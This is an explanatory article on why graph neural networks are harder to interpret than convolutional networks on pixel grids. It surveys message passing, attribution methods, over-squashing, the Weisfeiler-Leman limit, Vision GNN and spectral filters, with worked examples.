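# Interpreting graph neural networks: why irregular graphs make it harder than for convolutional networks on grids, and the methods proposed

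## Grids, graphs and the networks that run on them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the connections between pairs of them (edges). Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and the same designs also run on citation networks, social networks and maps of interacting proteins. GNNs are related to convolutional neural networks, which compute on regular grids such as the pixels of an image and drove much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s.

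Interpreting a network means working out how it arrives at its outputs, in terms a person can follow. Researchers have partly done this for convolutional networks but have made less progress with GNNs, in large part because general graphs lack the regular structure of a grid.

### Convolution on a pixel grid

A greyscale image is a table of numbers, one for each pixel. A convolutional layer processes it with a second, much smaller table of weights, the kernel, commonly three rows by three columns. The layer lays the kernel over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath, and adds up the nine products to get one output number. Then it moves the kernel over by one pixel and repeats the sum with the same nine weights. With $x$ for the image, $w$ for the kernel and $y$ for the output, the value at row $i$ and column $j$ is

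$$y_{i,j} = \sum_{a=-1}^{1}\ \sum_{b=-1}^{1} w_{a,b}\; x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

Each of the nine positions has its own weight. Suppose the kernel has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over a patch with dark pixels (0) on the left and bright ones (1) on the right, the output is 3. Over the mirror image it is −3, and over a uniform patch it is 0. So this kernel detects vertical edges and also tells which side is the bright one. It can do so only because "left" and "right" mean the same thing at every pixel of every image. (Here the weights are chosen by hand for illustration; in practice training sets them.)

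A fully connected layer flattens the image into a list and gives every input its own weight for every output. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) point out in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that such a layer ignores the order of the pixels along the two axes, whereas a convolution preserves it. Convolution also needs far fewer weights. A 3×3 kernel fits on a 4×4 image in four places, so a convolutional layer turns 16 numbers into 4 using nine weights, while a fully connected layer would need 64.

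Real layers have many kernels. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), so a 3×3 kernel for it has 27 weights, and each kernel produces its own output grid, or feature map. The next layer takes all these feature maps as its input channels. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to every number, often the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Many networks also include pooling steps, which shrink a feature map by keeping the average or maximum of each small window. People often use "unit" to mean one channel of an image network, taken across all positions.

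### Graphs as input

To represent a graph in a computer, we number its nodes from 1 to $N$ and record its edges in the adjacency matrix $A$. This is an $N \times N$ table with a 1 in row $v$ and column $w$ if an edge joins nodes $v$ and $w$, and a 0 otherwise. A second table, $X$, lists numerical features for each node. If the nodes are atoms, these might record the element and its valence. Edges can also have features, such as the type of bond. Because a graph itself has no rows or columns, the numbering is arbitrary, and changing it must not change the network's answer, a requirement called permutation symmetry.

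An image is also a graph, but a very regular one. If edges join each pixel to the pixels around it, every interior pixel has eight neighbours, a border pixel has five and a corner pixel has three, as *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (2021) notes. In a citation network, by contrast, the number of neighbours may range from one to hundreds.

Two tasks recur in the literature. Node classification assigns a label to each node. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) applied it to Cora, a citation network with 2,708 documents as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each document has a list of features recording the words in it and belongs to one of seven classes. Their model trains on the labels of only 20 documents per class and predicts the rest from the words and links. Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph. In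 *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier. The output can also be a quantity instead of a class, such as the energy needed to pull a molecule apart.

### Message passing

Most GNNs handle these tasks by message passing: each node updates its state from its own state and a pooled summary of its neighbours' states. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit a single pair of formulas:

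$$m_v^{t+1} = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M_t\big(h_v^t,\, h_w^t,\, e_{vw}\big), \qquad h_v^{t+1} = U_t\big(h_v^t,\, m_v^{t+1}\big)$$

The state $h_v^t$ is a list of numbers that describes node $v$ after $t$ layers, and is initially the node's features. $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, and $e_{vw}$ is the features of the edge between $v$ and $w$. The function $M_t$ computes one message per neighbour, the sum pools the messages, and $U_t$ combines the pooled message with the node's own state. Training fits both functions, and every node uses the same ones. For node classification, the network predicts a label from each node's final state. For graph classification, it first pools the final states of all the nodes into one list, for instance by summing or averaging, and predicts the graph's label from that list.

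Neighbours can be pooled with a sum, a mean or a maximum, and the choice affects what information is kept. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) showed in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* that a mean keeps the proportions of different neighbours but loses their number, a maximum loses repeats, and a sum can preserve the full collection.

The best-known message-passing layer is the one Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network (GCN). They derived it as a simplification of spectral filters, an older way of defining convolution on a graph. For the whole graph at once, the layer is

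$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\, H^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right)$$

where row $v$ of $H^{(l)}$ is the state of node $v$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trainable weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with 1s added down the diagonal, so that every node counts as its own neighbour. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the row sums of $\tilde A$, that is, each node's number of neighbours plus one. Written for a single node, the same formula is easier to read:

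$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(\ \sum_{w \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{h_w^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\, \tilde d_w}}\ \right)$$

The layer multiplies each neighbour's state by the same matrix $W^{(l)}$, scales it down according to how many neighbours the two nodes have, and adds up the results. The scaling keeps the values of well-connected nodes from growing too large. Whereas a 3×3 kernel has a separate weight for each position around the centre, this layer distinguishes neighbours only by their states and by the scaling, which depends on edge counts that training cannot adjust. For Cora, Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers and turned the final numbers into class probabilities.

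Two variants are common. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues drops the scaling, adds the plain sum of the neighbours' states to $(1+\epsilon)$ times the node's own state, where $\epsilon$ is a fixed or learned number, and passes the result through a small neural network. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the graph attention network (GAT), which computes a learned score for each neighbour from the two nodes' states, normalises the scores to sum to one, and uses them as the weights of the sum. Researchers have since built more elaborate designs that can tell more graphs apart, but according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), none has replaced the plain sum in routine use.

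### An example with four nodes

The plain sum can be followed by hand on a small graph where nodes A, B and C form a triangle and a fourth node, D, is connected only to C. Each node has one number as its feature: A has 1, B and C have 0, and D has 2. Each of the network's two layers replaces every node's value with the sum of its own value and its neighbours' values. This is the GIN update with $\epsilon$ set to 0 and the small neural network left out.

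| Node | Row of the adjacency matrix (A, B, C, D) | Feature | After layer one | After layer two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| D | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

In the first layer, C adds its own 0 to A's 1, B's 0 and D's 2, which makes 3. In the second layer, it adds that 3 to its neighbours' new values, 1, 1 and 2, which makes 7. A network that classifies whole graphs might then sum the last column and predict from the total, 22.

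Some mixing already occurs. D's feature has no effect on A in the first layer, because no edge joins them, but it reaches A through C in the second. A, B and D all end with the value 5, although they started from 1, 0 and 2. A and B had to match because each sums over the same three nodes. D's 5 is the sum of its own 2 and C's 3, but a reader can't tell this from the value alone.

A GCN layer would weight the same inputs differently. With a trainable weight of 1 and no nonlinear function, C's value after the first layer would be $1/\sqrt{12} + 2/\sqrt{8}$, or just under 1, compared with 3 for the plain sum.

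### The tools that made image networks partly readable

Researchers relied mainly on three kinds of tool to interpret image networks. One is the heat map over pixels. In a linear model, the weight on a pixel would measure how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed this gradient in a single backward pass and displayed its size at each pixel. The bright regions tended to fall on the object. The researchers tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition, with a network that had never trained on object locations. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose training did include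 locations.

The same paper also used gradients to change the image so as to raise the score. One starts from a blank or random image and adjusts the pixels step by step to maximise the class score or the activity of some unit inside the network. The resulting picture shows what excites that unit. Without constraints, the procedure yields high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognisable, according to *Feature Visualization* (2017), so practitioners penalise such noise or keep shifting and rotating the image slightly as they optimise. Even then, some units are hard to describe, such as one in that article that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

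In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched channels to human concepts automatically. They assembled images in which people had outlined nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. For each channel, they marked the regions where its activity was in the top 0.5%. They then scored its match with a concept by dividing the area where these regions overlapped the concept's outlines by the total area the two covered. A channel that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector for that concept. Earlier studies had found individual units that detected table lamps and bicycle wheels. Bau and colleagues found such detectors in many networks, mostly for colours and textures in the early layers, with more for objects and parts in the late ones. They also rotated the 256 channels of one layer at random, replacing each channel with a mixture of all of them.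 A network can compute exactly the same outputs from the rotated channels, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. The match between concepts and single channels therefore results from how these networks train and is not necessary for their performance.

"Partly readable" is about the strongest description the evidence supports. The threshold of 0.04 is low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that even in the network Bau and colleagues rated most interpretable, few units exceed it and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The method also does not show that the network uses a matching unit to recognise the concept. Testing that would require removing the unit and seeing what fails. A longer version of the original study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017),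 reports that detectors emerge in most image networks, but their number varies widely with the architecture and the training data.

### What "interpreting" can mean

Researchers use heat maps for attribution, which means identifying the parts of one input that mattered to one output. They use optimised images and concept detectors to study the network itself and find what features it forms internally.

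In the four-node example, the attribution question has an exact answer. Setting D's feature to 0 and rerunning the two layers reduces C's value from 7 to 3, so D accounts for 4 of the 7 and A for the other 3. The question about internal features hardly arises, since each node holds a single number. In a working GNN, each node's state may have hundreds of entries, and interpreting it requires finding out what each entry, or combination of entries, represents.

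Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) observe in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* that most interpretability work on GNNs addresses attribution. The best-known methods, including GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, explain single predictions. The review of the field in *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025) names only one well-known method for describing a whole model: XGNN, which generates small graphs typical of what the model responds to. Even a description of a whole model may not explain how it works internally. *GnnXemplar* (2025) presents a method that summarises a GNN's behaviour in plain-English rules, but acknowledges that a fine-grained account of the mechanism "remains out of reach".

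An answer to either question can be good in two ways. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model used, and plausible if it matches what a human expert expects, whether or not the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about language models, but their argument for distinguishing the two applies to any network. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction. Such an explanation may be worse than none, because the judge will act on it.

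The same thing can happen with four nodes. Suppose a method explains C's 7 by pointing to the triangle A, B, C. The triangle by itself gives C only 3, and the other 4 comes from D. Yet a chemist used to seeing rings of atoms determine how a molecule behaves might well accept the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could judge by eye whether an explanation fits the model would already understand the model. Better performance by people who use the explanations doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though every explanation was false. Researchers can instead test faithfulness by deleting the supposedly important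 part of the input, or keeping only that part, and measuring how the output changes.

It is also tempting to accept a plausible explanation for a graph, because fewer people can spot a bad one. Anyone can see whether a heat map highlights the dog in a photo, but few people can look at a molecule and say which group of atoms should matter. Pope and colleagues think this makes explanations even more necessary for graphs than for images. Built-in explanations deserve the same suspicion. Veličković and colleagues suggested that the attention weights in a GAT might help with interpretation, but Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies that cast doubt on attention weights as explanations in language models. They treat any claim that a model is interpretable by design as unproven until someone tests it. They do not expect perfection, though. An explanation is simpler than the network it describes,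 so it will be inaccurate for some inputs, and it is useful to know how often and how badly.

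## Why irregular graphs make a network harder to interpret

Most arguments that networks on graphs are harder to interpret than networks on grids come from the introductions of surveys, which use them to justify the search for new methods. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin et al., 2023) names the lack of regular structure as the main obstacle, because nodes have varying numbers of edges. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2020) gives a longer list of reasons. Combined with proven results about message passing, these reasons form an argument with six premises, which vary considerably in strength.

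### No shared coordinates

In a set of passport photos, the pixel at row 40 and column 60 falls on roughly the same part of every face, so one can average a thousand heat maps to see whether a network relies on the eyes. Node 40 in one molecule needn't correspond to node 40 in the next, because the numbering is arbitrary. Resizing doesn't solve this because, as Yuan and colleagues note, two graphs can't be rescaled to the same number of nodes and edges the way photos can be rescaled to the same size.

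Permutation symmetry, the requirement that renumbering the nodes must not change the answer, also limits what a layer can do with a node's neighbours. In the four-node example, A started with 1 and D with 2, and C's value after the first layer was 3. If the two features are swapped, C still gets 3, because a sum does not depend on which neighbour had which number. A 3×3 kernel weights its nine positions separately, so one can print it as a small picture. The vertical-edge detector would show a dark column, a grey one and a bright one. The rows and columns of a GCN's weight matrix stand for feature channels, so printing the matrix would not show a spatial pattern.

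After two layers, the exchange does change C's value, which is now 8 instead of 7. This is because A's feature reaches C by three routes (waiting a step at A, passing through B, or waiting a step at C) and D's by only two. Researchers call such a route a walk. It has one step per layer, and a step can stay at the same node. So the network does respond to how the nodes are arranged, but the arrangement comes from the particular graph's edges and can't be seen in the learned weights.

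Researchers can still average explanations over many graphs if they line the graphs up by something other than node numbers. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) did this in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* for SchNet, a GNN that predicts properties of molecules, such as the dipole moment, which measures how far apart positive and negative charge are. They took 1,000 molecules, scaled each to length 1 along its dipole, projected every walk's score onto that line, and corrected for atom density. The averaged scores lined up with the positive and negative poles, as a chemist would expect.

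This works because atoms have positions in space and because "towards the positive pole" means the same thing in every molecule. A citation network offers no such direction. On the other hand, images deserve less credit here than they usually get. In an ordinary photo collection the dog stands on the left in one picture and on the right in the next, and an average heat map is a blur. What a grid always provides is a fixed meaning for "one pixel to the left", which is enough to make kernels readable. (A GNN that only ever runs on one graph is a special case, since node 40 is then always the same node.)

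### Neighbourhoods that vary and grow

The receptive field of a node or pixel is the part of the input that can affect it after a given number of layers. With 3×3 kernels, it is a square that grows by one pixel on each side per layer. On a graph, its size depends on how many neighbours the nodes have. The table gives the size of the receptive field for an interior pixel and for a node in two tree-like graphs, where routes that branch out from the node never rejoin.

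| Layers | Pixels, 3×3 kernels | Nodes, four neighbours each | Nodes, ten neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 25 | 17 | 101 |
| 3 | 49 | 53 | 911 |
| 4 | 81 | 161 | 8,201 |

The 911 nodes are the node itself, its 10 neighbours, their 90 other neighbours and the 810 nodes one step further out. A heat map for this node has 911 scores, most of them tiny. Suppose the network is a GCN with three layers, a weight of 1 and no nonlinear function. Each node pools eleven states, including its own, so each step of a walk multiplies the signal by 1/11, and 11³ = 1,331 three-step walks end at the node. The node's own feature arrives by 31 of these walks and has a weight of 2.3%. Each of the 810 outermost nodes has one walk and a weight of 0.08%. Together they carry 61% of the total weight, but none of them would stand out on the map.

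All of this has to fit into a state of fixed length. Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, named the resulting loss over-squashing. They tested it with a puzzle on binary trees. Each leaf has a letter and a distinct number of marked neighbours, the root also has some number of marked neighbours, and the network must output the letter of the leaf whose number matches the root's. The matching changes from tree to tree, so the root needs information from every leaf. GCN and GIN solved the puzzle up to depth three. At depth four GCN reached only 70%, and at depth five no design solved it. These are training accuracies, so the networks could not even memorise the answers. GAT solved trees one level deeper than GCN did. Alon and Yahav attribute this to attention, which lets the root ignore the branch without the answer at the last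 step, so one state has to hold information from only half the leaves.

Alon and Yahav suspect that GNNs trained on long-range problems fit short-range signals and chance patterns in the training set instead of long-range signals. If so, an explanation that points to a distant atom because it matters chemically would be plausible but unfaithful to what the network computes.

Later work tied the loss to particular edges. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, blamed edges with negative curvature, roughly those that bridge two clusters and have few triangles or four-sided loops around them. Their bound, as Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, restate it, concerns a node $u$ that lies $r$ steps from $v$:

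$$\left|\frac{\partial h_v^{(r+1)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}}\right| \;\le\; (\alpha\beta)^{r+1}\,\big(\hat A^{\,r+1}\big)_{vu}, \qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit how steep the learned functions can be, and the last factor adds up the weights of all walks of $r+1$ steps from $u$ to $v$. In the tree with ten neighbours per node, this sum is 3/1,331 for a node two steps away. The left side is the same kind of gradient that a saliency map displays, so a distant node will look faint on such a map unless the learned functions are steep enough to compensate.

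Kormann and colleagues doubt that any of this matters much in practice. They trained networks of 2 to 64 layers on common benchmarks. On Cora, a GCN's accuracy fell from 77.1% with two layers to 36.0% with eight. A variant designed to work with many layers scored 76.3% with both two and 64, so access to more distant nodes did not improve its accuracy. Three methods that rewire the graph to relieve bottlenecks brought no consistent improvement, though one raised the best score on a protein dataset from 66.5% to 72.9%. They think the information a label depends on usually lies within a few steps.

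Alon and Yahav would agree about Cora, because they exclude citation networks from their claim as short-range problems. But they report contrary evidence for molecules. On QM9, a set of about 130,000 small molecules, connecting every pair of atoms in only the last layer reduced the error of already tuned models by 42%.

Passing information can also be hard even over short distances. In *Short-Range Oversquashing*, Mishayev, Amir and colleagues (2025) built a task in which one hub connects $n$ sources to $n$ targets, and each target must fetch the label of its own source. Two layers are enough in principle, but all $n$ labels have to pass through the hub's state. Standard GNNs did worse as $n$ grew to 200, while a transformer, in which all nodes exchange information directly, scored 100%. Mishayev and colleagues also proved that the hub's state needs a minimum size of order $n \log n$. For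 200 sources and 32-bit numbers, their formula gives only about 21 entries. The networks had 256 or 1,024, so a lack of storage can't fully explain the poor results. They suspect that it is hard to train a network to pack a large collection into one state without distorting it.

The premise therefore holds for graphs with hubs or many edges and is weak for other graphs. Documents in Cora have four neighbours on average, and a two-layer network on such a graph typically uses fewer nodes to compute each output than two 3×3 convolutional layers use pixels.

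### Edges as both input and wiring

A convolutional network takes in an image at the first layer, and its connections are the same for every image. Schnake and colleagues point out that a GNN uses the input graph at every layer, because the graph determines which states feed into which.

The four-node graph shows what follows. Let the edge between C and D have a strength $\lambda$, where 1 is the real graph and 0 is the graph without that edge. D's value after two layers of plain sums is then

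$$h_D = 2 + \lambda + 2\lambda^2$$

The square appears because D's feature travels to C in the first layer and back over the same edge in the second. At $\lambda = 1$ the value is 5, and the gradient with respect to the edge, $1 + 4\lambda$, is also 5, which would credit the edge with the whole value. But deleting the edge lowers the value by only 3, to 2. The last term vanishes if the edge is deleted or if D's feature is 0, so the two produce it jointly, and any split of the credit between them is a convention. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) say in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that an explanation should consider node features and connections together.

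The best reply to this premise is that the entanglement has a simple form. Schnake and colleagues showed that for networks built from sums and ReLUs without constant terms, the output splits exactly into contributions that involve one edge per layer, and these split further into walks. C's value of 7 is the sum of three walks from A that contribute 1 each and two walks from D that contribute 2 each. The number of walks grows exponentially with depth, but *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) offers ways to find the important ones in polynomial time. For attribution, at least, the entanglement therefore means keeping track of many walks, but it doesn't prevent interpretation. A deep image network has the same problem. When Schnake and colleagues applied their method to one, they had to merge walks because there were too many.

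### Nothing between an edge and no edge

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the formula above gives D a value of 3. The calculation is valid, but its input is half a citation or half a friendship, and no dataset contains either.

Two methods for interpreting image networks rely on inputs that can vary continuously. The first generates an image that activates a unit by adjusting the pixels in small steps, which works because a slightly brighter pixel is still a valid pixel. An edge in an unweighted graph is either present or absent, but adjusting the adjacency matrix in this way produces fractional entries that weakly connect every node to every other. The second method, soft masking, scores parts of the input by scaling them by values between 0 and 1, and it also produces fractional edges when applied to a graph. Yuan and colleagues raise both problems and add that a fractional mask can introduce new evidence,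 so that the network responds to the mask itself.

The discreteness of edges rules out little beyond copying the image tools directly. Images raise similar problems. The worry about introduced evidence comes from work on image masks, and unconstrained optimisation of pixels also yields inputs unlike any photograph. GNNs also already compute with fractions. A GCN multiplies A's state by 0.29 on its way to C, and a GAT computes a fractional weight for every neighbour. A faded edge is mainly a problem for the person reading the result, who can look at a dim region of a photo but has to decide whether an edge of 0.4 counts. One can also insist on whole edges and search among them, but that means giving up ordinary gradient descent.

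### Graphs that people cannot read

Yuan and colleagues observe that graphs are less intuitive than images or text, and that in some graphs the nodes have no labels, so only the pattern of connections carries information and a score on a single node is meaningless. Drawing the graph may not help, because the layout is arbitrary. For example, a ring of six nodes becomes a tangle of crossing lines if the nodes are placed around a circle in shuffled order.

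People can find graphs hard to read, so Yuan and colleagues built three new datasets by turning sentences into graphs, which let people judge the explanations. How easily people can read a graph depends on what it represents. Schnake and colleagues explained a GNN that ran on the grammatical trees of film reviews, and a reader needs no training to follow the result. In a sentence with the words "didn't" and "like", a simpler model that only counted words treated "like" as praise, and the GNN did not. Most people can't read many grids either, such as chest X-rays. The claim that graphs are harder to read than grids is therefore fairer for the graphs researchers usually study than for graphs in general.

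### Structure the network cannot see

No message-passing network can tell a hexagon from a graph made of two separate triangles if all the nodes have the same features, though a person sees the difference at once. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours. If every node starts with the value 1 and each layer adds the neighbours' values to the node's own, every node in either graph has the value 3 after one layer and 9 after two, and the total is then 54 in both. More layers, learned weights or attention don't help, because every node still receives the same two messages as every other node.

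A procedure from the 1960s, the Weisfeiler-Leman test, marks the limit. It starts by giving all nodes with equal features the same colour. In each round, a node's new colour depends on its old colour and on the collection of its neighbours' colours. If the tallies of colours in two graphs ever differ, the graphs differ; if the colouring settles with equal tallies, the test is inconclusive. Xu and colleagues proved that whenever a message-passing network gives two graphs different outputs, this test separates them too. They also proved that a network can match the test if its pooling steps never merge different collections, and they designed GIN to meet that condition. (Logicians have used the same limit to describe exactly what such networks can compute.)

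The same limit applies to connected graphs of real substances. Decalin has two six-sided carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-sided rings with a bond between them. Each has ten carbons, which can be paired across the two molecules so that the numbers of neighbours match at every step outward. A GNN that receives only atoms and bonds must therefore predict the same properties for both. A chemist would find it natural if an explanation of decalin's prediction highlighted a six-sided ring, but the explanation would be wrong because the model can't distinguish that ring from a five-sided one.

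In practice such pairs may be rare. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) reports that the test can tell apart most graphs in common benchmarks, because their nodes vary in features and number of neighbours. Pertl and colleagues trained networks to recognise combinations of rings, and some did so perfectly with only each node's number of neighbours as input. In *Provably Powerful Graph Networks* (2019), Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues exceeded the limit with networks that process larger groups of nodes, though these need more computation.

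However, different outputs for two graphs do not show that the network detected the ring, because it may have separated them by counting carbons with three neighbours. A shape that people see in a drawing of a graph is a human category, and one has to test whether a message-passing network responds to it.

### Small networks and legible molecules

Much of this seems less troubling for the GNNs used in practice. According to Mishayev and colleagues, message-passing networks usually succeed only with two to four layers, while leading image networks may have hundreds. The inputs can also be small. A QM9 molecule has about 18 atoms, so removing each atom in turn takes 18 runs of the network, removing each pair takes 153, and testing every possible subset takes about 262,000, which is feasible on one computer. Kakkad and colleagues list the combinatorial nature of graphs among the difficulties,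 because the important substructure is one of very many, but a small molecule has far fewer subsets than an image. Even a photo divided coarsely into 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁶.

When a graph network has only a few layers, irregularity need not make attribution harder on small molecules, provided one can define what removing an atom or an edge means. This does not hold for a social network, where the nodes within two steps of a popular account may make up a large part of the graph. Having few layers also does not make each layer's states easier to interpret, because pooling still combines the signals of many neighbours in the same entries.

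Chemists can also read molecular graphs, so they can check what an explanation shows about a model against known chemistry. Schnake and colleagues explained SchNet's prediction of how much energy it takes to break up paracetamol. Walks that stayed on one atom or crossed only one bond contributed most. Bonds in the ring and double bonds raised the predicted energy, and regions with single bonds lowered it. Averaged over 1,000 molecules, the contribution per bond rose from single to double to triple bonds, in line with their known strength, although SchNet receives no bond types as input.

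Explanations are harder to interpret when they involve more than one bond. For the dipole moment of the same molecule, Schnake and colleagues describe the contributions of two-edge walks as "rather complex and spatially less resolved". Agreement with textbook chemistry also mainly shows that an explanation is plausible. Yuan and colleagues point out that much domain knowledge in chemistry and biology is still missing, and people would most like to learn from a model where it is. A chemist can confirm an explanation that matches the textbook, but has much less to check it against when it doesn't.

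### Images recast as graphs

A more basic objection is that an image is itself a graph, and networks that run on images can be partly interpreted, so the graph can't be what makes a network hard to interpret. Schnake and colleagues treated VGG-16, a convolutional network, as a GNN on a lattice of pixels. For a photo of a teapot, the relevant walks followed local edges in the third block of layers, converged on the handle, spout and knob in the fourth, and on the centre of the pot in the fifth. For a dumbbell, a heat map would have shown only that the weight and the arm holding it both mattered, but walks from the two regions met near the wrist, which suggests that the network had merged them into one concept.

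So a method made for graphs works on a grid and even improves on the usual tools there, but it relied on the grid's regular spacing. Each block of VGG-16 has a receptive field seven pixels wide, so points seven pixels apart don't interfere, and Schnake and colleagues could process a whole lattice of them at once. This reduced the work to about 49 backward passes per block, whatever the size of the image. An irregular graph has no fixed spacing that guarantees its points won't interfere. The difficulty therefore comes from irregularity, since a pixel grid is also a graph.

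*Vision GNN* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2022) comes close to isolating the effect of irregularity, because it keeps the photographs and changes mainly the structure. It cuts a photo into 196 patches, makes each patch a node, and links it to the 9 to 18 patches whose states are most similar to its own. One version classified 82.1% of test photos correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and beat convolutional networks and transformers that used similar amounts of computation. So the task and the accuracy are about the same as for a grid network, and the patches are as legible as any photo.

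The network builds a new graph for every image and at every layer, so, as *ViGEO* (2024) notes, a patch with the same content will probably have its neighbours in different places in two images. Unlike in a convolutional network, the patch to the left has no fixed role. Han and colleagues add an encoding of each patch's position to its features, which restores some of the information that the graph discards.

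Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Vision GNNs*, used 10,000 ImageNet photos to measure how a trained model links image patches in its graphs. In the first two layers, linked patches were on average 3.5 patches apart and looked alike, with a similarity of 0.70. In the last two, they were 8.9 apart and the similarity was 0.31. A score for how well the links kept object and background separate also fell, from 0.236 to 0.088. Meanwhile, the accuracy of predictions read out at each depth rose from 0.8% to 68.6%, so the network was most accurate in the layers whose graphs are hardest to make sense of by eye.

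Chaidos and colleagues nevertheless call such graphs inherently interpretable, because each edge shows which regions the model treated as relevant. *i-WiViG* (2025) instead argues that these models lack interpretability, because they do not reveal which spatial interactions matter for a prediction. The design of the layer supports the second view. For each channel, Vision GNN keeps only the largest difference between a patch and its neighbours, so most of the visible links may contribute nothing to that channel. An edge shows that information could have passed between two patches, but not whether it changed the prediction.

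Attribution seems to be less affected by the change from grids to irregular graphs. *Graph Neural Networks for Image Classification and Reinforcement Learning using Graph representations* (2022) divided photos into superpixels, irregular patches of similar colour, and computed the gradient for each one. The high scores fell on the tyres of a car and the torso of a deer, much as they might on a pixel heat map. These few pictures don't test faithfulness, but they fit the other evidence that a person can read the map when each node has a place in an image.

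None of these studies measures how much harder irregular graphs make interpretation. Chaidos and colleagues state that they do not compare their method with heat maps for convolutional networks. Patel (2022), in *Exploring Explainability Methods for Graph Neural Networks*, applied GNN explainers to superpixel images and showed heat maps from a convolutional network only as an illustration. Longa and colleagues tested ten explainers on eight GNN designs but did not include a grid network. Pertl and colleagues argue in their introduction that a GNN's internal features are "unusually hard" to understand, but their experiments do not test this. The claim that irregular graphs make networks harder to interpret rests on argument, on theorems about the limits of message passing, and on experiments about signal loss that were designed for other purposes.

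A direct test would be to train a convolutional network and a Vision GNN to the same accuracy on the same photos, delete the patches that each explanation ranks highest, and compare how far the predictions fall. This would answer only part of the question, because patches have positions, people can interpret them, and their varied features make the Weisfeiler-Leman limit mostly irrelevant. The test would therefore mainly measure the effect of growing neighbourhoods and of connections that change with the input.

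## Networks whose filters belong to one particular graph

The lack of shared coordinates is not a problem for a GNN that runs on only one graph. *Spectral Networks and Deep Locally Connected Networks on Graphs* (Bruna, Szlam and colleagues, 2013) covers such cases, including a network of weather stations where the measurements change but the stations stay in place. However, the filters in the paper's best-known design depend so closely on the training graph that the learned weights have no fixed meaning on any other graph.

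### The frequencies of a graph

A convolution on a grid multiplies each of the wave patterns that make up an image by a number, much as an equaliser turns some frequencies of a sound up and others down. Bruna and colleagues extended this idea to graphs, which requires another set of patterns to replace the waves.

These patterns come from the graph Laplacian, the matrix $L = D - A$. Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each node's number of neighbours. For a signal $x$, which has one number per node,

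$$x^\top L\,x = \sum_{\text{edges } (v,w)} (x_v - x_w)^2$$

This sum is small if neighbours have similar values and large if the values jump across edges. An eigenvector of $L$ is a signal $u$ that $L$ only rescales, so that $Lu = \lambda u$. If $u$ has length 1, the sum above equals its eigenvalue $\lambda$. The eigenvalue therefore measures how sharply the pattern varies along the edges, and researchers treat it as a frequency. A path of three nodes, 1–2–3, has three such patterns:

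| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector (before scaling to length 1) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | the same value everywhere |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1) | one end against the other |
| 3 | (1, −2, 1) | the middle against both ends |

A spectral filter splits a signal into these patterns, multiplies each by a weight $\theta_k$ and adds them up again:

$$y = \sum_{k} \theta_k\,(u_k^\top x)\,u_k$$

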